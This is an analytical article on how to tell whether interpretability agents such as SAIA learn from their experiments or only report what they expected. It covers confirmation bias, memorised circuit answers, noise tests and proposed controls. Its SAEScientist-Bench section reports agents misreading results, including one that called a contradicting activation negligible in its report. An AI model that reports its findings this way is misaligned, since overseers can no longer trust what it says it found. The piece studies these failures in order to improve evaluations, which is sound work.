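A language model has learned a lot about everyday scenes before it receives any test images. If asked what a detector might wrongly rely on, it would probably name a beach for a surfboard detector and a woman wearing the apron for an apron detector. An agent could therefore name a common dependency without learning anything from its experiments.

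Three of SAIA's five findings about CLIP and YOLOv8 link teachers to classrooms, scientists to laboratories and pedestrians to crosswalks, and most people could have guessed all three. The scores on photographs supported them, so they may well be true. But if the agent would have reported them regardless of the scores, it would also have reported them for a model with no such dependency.

Prior knowledge is useful too, because an agent without any would have to test attributes at random. It does harm when the agent never thinks of an unexpected attribute, or when it accepts weak evidence for an expected one. Rott Shaham and colleagues found that MAIA was prone to both confirmation bias and conclusions from small samples, and these two problems make each other worse. For example, suppose a tie detector treats men and women alike, but the agent expects men to score higher. It compares a few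 pictures of each and reruns the experiment only when the women come out ahead. Each comparison favours men half the time by chance, so the probability that the agent "confirms" its guess within three tries is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^3 = 0.875$$

SAIA's instructions let the agent rerun an experiment when it is unsure, so this could happen in a real run.

### Dependencies that run against expectation

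The most direct evidence from vision comes from the 30 counterfactual models that Li and colleagues built, which reverse the usual association. One example is an apron detector that prefers men. An agent that only repeated the usual association would get these models backwards. At both reliance strengths, SAIA's descriptions of them had lower predictiveness scores than its descriptions of models with the usual association, but the scores still rose over the rounds. Li and colleagues think the backbone's prior knowledge probably explains the gap, because it may limit the hypotheses the agent considers and lead to confirmation bias.

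A count of correct answers would allow a rough estimate of how often the agent guesses. Suppose a share $g$ of runs end with the usual association whatever the scores are, and the other runs find the right answer with probability $p$. The success rates are then

$$P_{\text{usual}} = g + (1-g)\,p, \qquad P_{\text{reversed}} = (1-g)\,p$$

and the difference between them is $g$. If an agent were right about 80% of the usual models and 60% of the reversed ones, it would be guessing in 20% of its runs and finding the answer in 75% of the rest. Li and colleagues published average predictiveness scores, not counts of correct answers, so their results don't give a value for $g$.

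The formula also assumes, perhaps wrongly, that experiments work equally well on both groups. Li and colleagues point out that the reversed associations are unusual for the image generator as well as for the backbone. FairFace, which detects the wearer's sex in these models, might also make more mistakes on women in men's clothes, which would weaken the dependency. A fair comparison would measure each group's scores against the scores of that group's correct descriptions. If the correct descriptions of the reversed models also scored lower, that part of the gap would not be due to the agent.

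The rise over the rounds shows that self-evaluation corrects wrong guesses, but not that the agent's own experiments were informative. A guess in the wrong direction is the easiest to catch. If the agent says that women raise the apron score when in fact men do, nearly all of its 20 predictions will be wrong, and it only has to reverse its answer. An agent that suspected a colour and guessed a different one of the benchmark's five colours in each round would need three rounds on average to find the right one, and most of SAIA's runs take two to four. The description at the end of the first round, before any feedback from self-evaluation, is therefore a better measure of what the agent learned from its own experiments.

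### What varied hypotheses can show

SAIA's hypotheses about a single test model were on average less alike than the correct descriptions of all 130 models, and Li and colleagues conclude that SAIA explores a wide range of explanations. But this variety doesn't show that the hypotheses came from the experiments, because a language model could suggest a varied list for a tie detector, such as men, offices, suits and bright light, without seeing any images. The comparison also doesn't show whether SAIA tested each hypothesis fairly.

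The baseline is hard to interpret. If the correct descriptions share a sentence pattern, as the two sample answers in SAIA's instructions do, the repeated wording would raise their similarity.

Comparing hypotheses about different models with the same target concept would be more informative. The benchmark includes nine tie detectors, of which five prefer a colour and the other four prefer men, women, older people or younger people. An agent might start with similar hypotheses for all nine, but its lists should diverge as results come in if it learns from the scores, and stay similar if it ignores them. Li and colleagues could check this with the hypotheses they have already collected.

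### An agent that already knew the answer

The clearest example of an agent with prior knowledge of the answer comes from research on language models, in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* by Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), three of whom also worked on MAIA and SAIA. They studied circuits, groups of components in a language model that together perform a task. The best-known circuit lets GPT-2 small complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Earlier researchers had traced this ability to 18 attention heads, components that move information between words.

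The agent, which runs on Claude Opus 4.1, receives a list of the components in a circuit and has to work out what each one does. It can check which words a head attends to and which next words the head's output makes more likely. It can also replace a head's output with its output on another sentence and see how the model's answer changes.

The six tasks were:

- the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small
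- the same task in a second model, Pythia-160M
- completing an acronym
- choosing a later year than a given one
- recalling an object's colour
- tracking which object is in which box.

Another language model, GPT-5, compared the agent's explanations with the published ones. As a baseline, the researchers gave Claude a fixed set of experimental results and had it write explanations in a single pass.

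The agent made 6,382 tool calls, about 14 for each component it analysed, but did no better overall than the single-pass system. Neither consistently matched the published explanations. In the vision tests, by contrast, agents that ran experiments usually did better than methods that did not.

Claude's memory may have helped both systems. When the researchers asked Claude to describe the Mary-and-John circuit without running any experiments, it placed at least 16 of the 18 heads in the right functional groups. It did not recognise the box-tracking circuit, but it still guessed an explanation close to the published one. The judge, GPT-5, could also recall parts of the Mary-and-John circuit.

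Haklay and colleagues discovered the memorisation only by testing for it, as nothing in the agent's work made it obvious. Claude did not mention that it recognised the task, most of its explanations did not use the published terms, and some of its answers were wrong.

The published explanations were not fully reliable either. One attention head in Pythia-160M was supposed to attend to the previous word, but in 150 new examples it gave that word the most attention only 42% of the time. An agent that reported this accurately could lose marks for disagreeing with the published explanation. This is less of a problem with composed vision models because the researchers choose which attribute the model relies on.

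SAIA's backbone, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was released before Li and colleagues published their benchmark, so it cannot have memorised the answers. But the paper's appendix lists every dependency in the benchmark, and newer backbones may have been trained on that list. Researchers who test a newer agent should therefore use new combinations of objects and attributes.

### How much noise can the agent tolerate?

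Haklay and colleagues next tested whether the two systems used the experimental results at all. On the Mary-and-John task, they mixed each result with a randomly shuffled copy of itself:

$$\text{noisy result} = (1-\eta)\cdot\text{original} + \eta\cdot\text{shuffled}$$

Here $\eta$ is the noise level, from 0 to 1. The accuracy of both systems changed little up to $\eta = 0.7$, then fell sharply.

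The researchers take the sharp fall as a sign that the systems relied more on the evidence than on memory. Lower noise levels made no difference, which could mean either that the systems used memory or that they could still detect the pattern through the noise. The researchers conclude that memorisation alone cannot explain the results.

A simple calculation shows why the pattern might survive. Suppose a head gives the right name 0.87 of its attention in a 15-word sentence and divides the rest equally among the other words. Shuffling moves the 0.87 to a random word, which changes from sentence to sentence. The averages over many sentences would be:

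| Noise level | Right name | Each other word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.87 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.04 |
| 0.7 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

At a noise level of 0.7, meaning 70% of each result is noise, the right name still gets about six times as much attention as any other word, so a system that compares several sentences could find the pattern.

The sharp fall shows that the systems respond to results, but not that they needed them to find the right answer. An agent that remembers the right answer may still abandon it when the results contradict it. To find out what an agent can do without evidence, researchers have to withhold the results altogether.

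### Good experiments, misread results

An agent can also design a good experiment and then misread the result. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents three times on each of 20 tasks. In each task, the agent had to choose, from 131,072 features inside the language model Gemma-2-9B-IT, one that represents a given concept, such as Portuguese text. The agent wrote test sentences, saw how strongly the features responded, and submitted one feature.

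The researchers compared the agents' choices with reference features that experts had selected. Kimi K3 scored best on the first and last measures, and a different agent scored best on each of the others.

| Measure (maximum 100, except overall) | Best agent | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Separating the concept from similar texts | 92.9 | 98.9 |
| Steering the model towards the concept | 31.5 | 57.8 |
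| Overall, including a rank score | 65.8 | 85.6 |

Steering means strengthening the feature while Gemma writes, for example to see whether Gemma then replies in Portuguese. The agents came close to the experts on separation but not on steering. The experts had an advantage on separation because the researchers had also used the test texts to check the expert features.

One agent, Claude Opus 5, handled the concept "cat" well. A candidate feature responded at 32.9 to a sentence about a cat, but also at 44.0 to "copycat killer" and 24.5 to "catalytic converter". The agent concluded that the feature was detecting the letters "cat" and rejected it.

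The same agent failed on Portuguese. It sensibly tested its chosen feature on the same passage in three languages. The feature responded at 4.5 to the English version, 3.8 to the Portuguese and 1.2 to the Spanish, but the agent submitted it anyway. Another agent, GLM-5.2, was looking for a feature that represents patients' symptoms. The feature it chose responded at 70.3 to a patient history with no symptoms, and the agent dismissed this response as negligible in its report.

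Agents with similar final scores can work very differently. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 had almost the same overall score (65.4 and 65.0) and chose the expert's feature in 25 and 24 of 60 runs, respectively. But in 21 runs Sonnet saw the expert's feature among its results and never tested it, compared with five runs for Opus. Opus tested the expert's feature and then chose a different one in 27 runs, compared with nine for Sonnet.

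These results apply only partly to vision audits. Tan and colleagues told each agent which concept to look for, so their benchmark doesn't test whether an agent falls back on stereotypes. Some of the misreadings may be due to carelessness rather than confirmation bias, although GLM-5.2's dismissal of an unwelcome result looks like confirmation bias. The agents also worked with text, while SAIA's agent has to judge pictures as well, but both tasks require comparing scores between groups. All ten agents use newer models than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a newer model alone may not solve the problem.

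### Controls for a vision audit

Four controls would help separate learning from guessing. The table shows what each would probably find.

| Control | If the agent reports what it expected | If the agent learns from its experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Guess without images | The guess matches the agent's answer | The two often differ |
| Shuffled scores | The usual association keeps appearing | The answers vary from run to run |
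| Reversed associations | The answer has the wrong direction | The answer has the right direction |
| Review of the experiments | The scores don't support the answer | The scores support the answer |

In one control, the backbone guesses from the target concept and the usual instructions, without tools or images. Its answer is evaluated in the same way as the agent's. Li and colleagues did not run this control; even their simplest baseline saw the exemplars. The nearest equivalent is MAIA's test on dog breeds, where GPT-4V did much worse when it only captioned exemplars than when it could run experiments.

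SAIA's benchmark limits how often an agent could be right by guessing from the target concept alone. The appendix lists 131 models but only 39 different target concepts. Nine of the models detect ties, for example, and a system that knows only the concept must give the same answer for all nine. If that answer names one attribute, it can be right for at most one of them. Across the benchmark, such a system could be right about at most 39 models, or 30%. An agent that named the exact attribute much more often than this must have learned something from the images or scores.

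An auditor of a real model can use the same control. If the backbone predicts classrooms without any images, the finding about teachers may still be true, but it needs more support from photographs. The finding that YOLOv8 favours cyclists seen from behind or at an angle would be more convincing if the backbone never predicted it without images.

In a shuffled-score test, the agent works as usual, but a program randomly reassigns the scores among pictures that contain the target concept. The scores then carry no information about any attribute. SAIA's instructions still require the agent to report a bias, so its answer would reveal what it expected. Suppose 20 runs on a tie detector all end with a claim about the wearer's sex, and 18 say that men score higher. If the agent were equally likely to name either sex, the chance of 18 or more such answers would be about 0.02%.

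Haklay and colleagues ran a version of this control on the Mary-and-John task, but Li and colleagues did not run it on SAIA. Li and colleagues' test with blank prompts spoiled the images but left the scores correct, so it measured whether the agent notices bad images.

Li and colleagues have run a control with reversed associations, but only for sex and age. SAIA's instructions mention both as possible sources of bias, so the agent only had to find the direction of the association. A harder version would use arbitrary attributes. For example, a bus detector could give higher scores when there is a dog in the picture, and the agent's prior knowledge would suggest neither the attribute nor the direction.

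SAIA can save each run as a report with its prompts, pictures and scores. A reviewer could check whether any experiment might have contradicted the conclusion, and whether the agent reran only experiments whose results went against its expectations. A second language model could also write its own conclusion from the pictures and scores, without seeing the agent's analysis. Li and colleagues described individual runs but did not publish a systematic review, whereas Tan and colleagues counted what their agents tested and ignored.

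A program can do part of this work by recalculating the score difference for the attribute in the final answer. In the Portuguese example, it would only have needed to compare 3.8 with 4.5.
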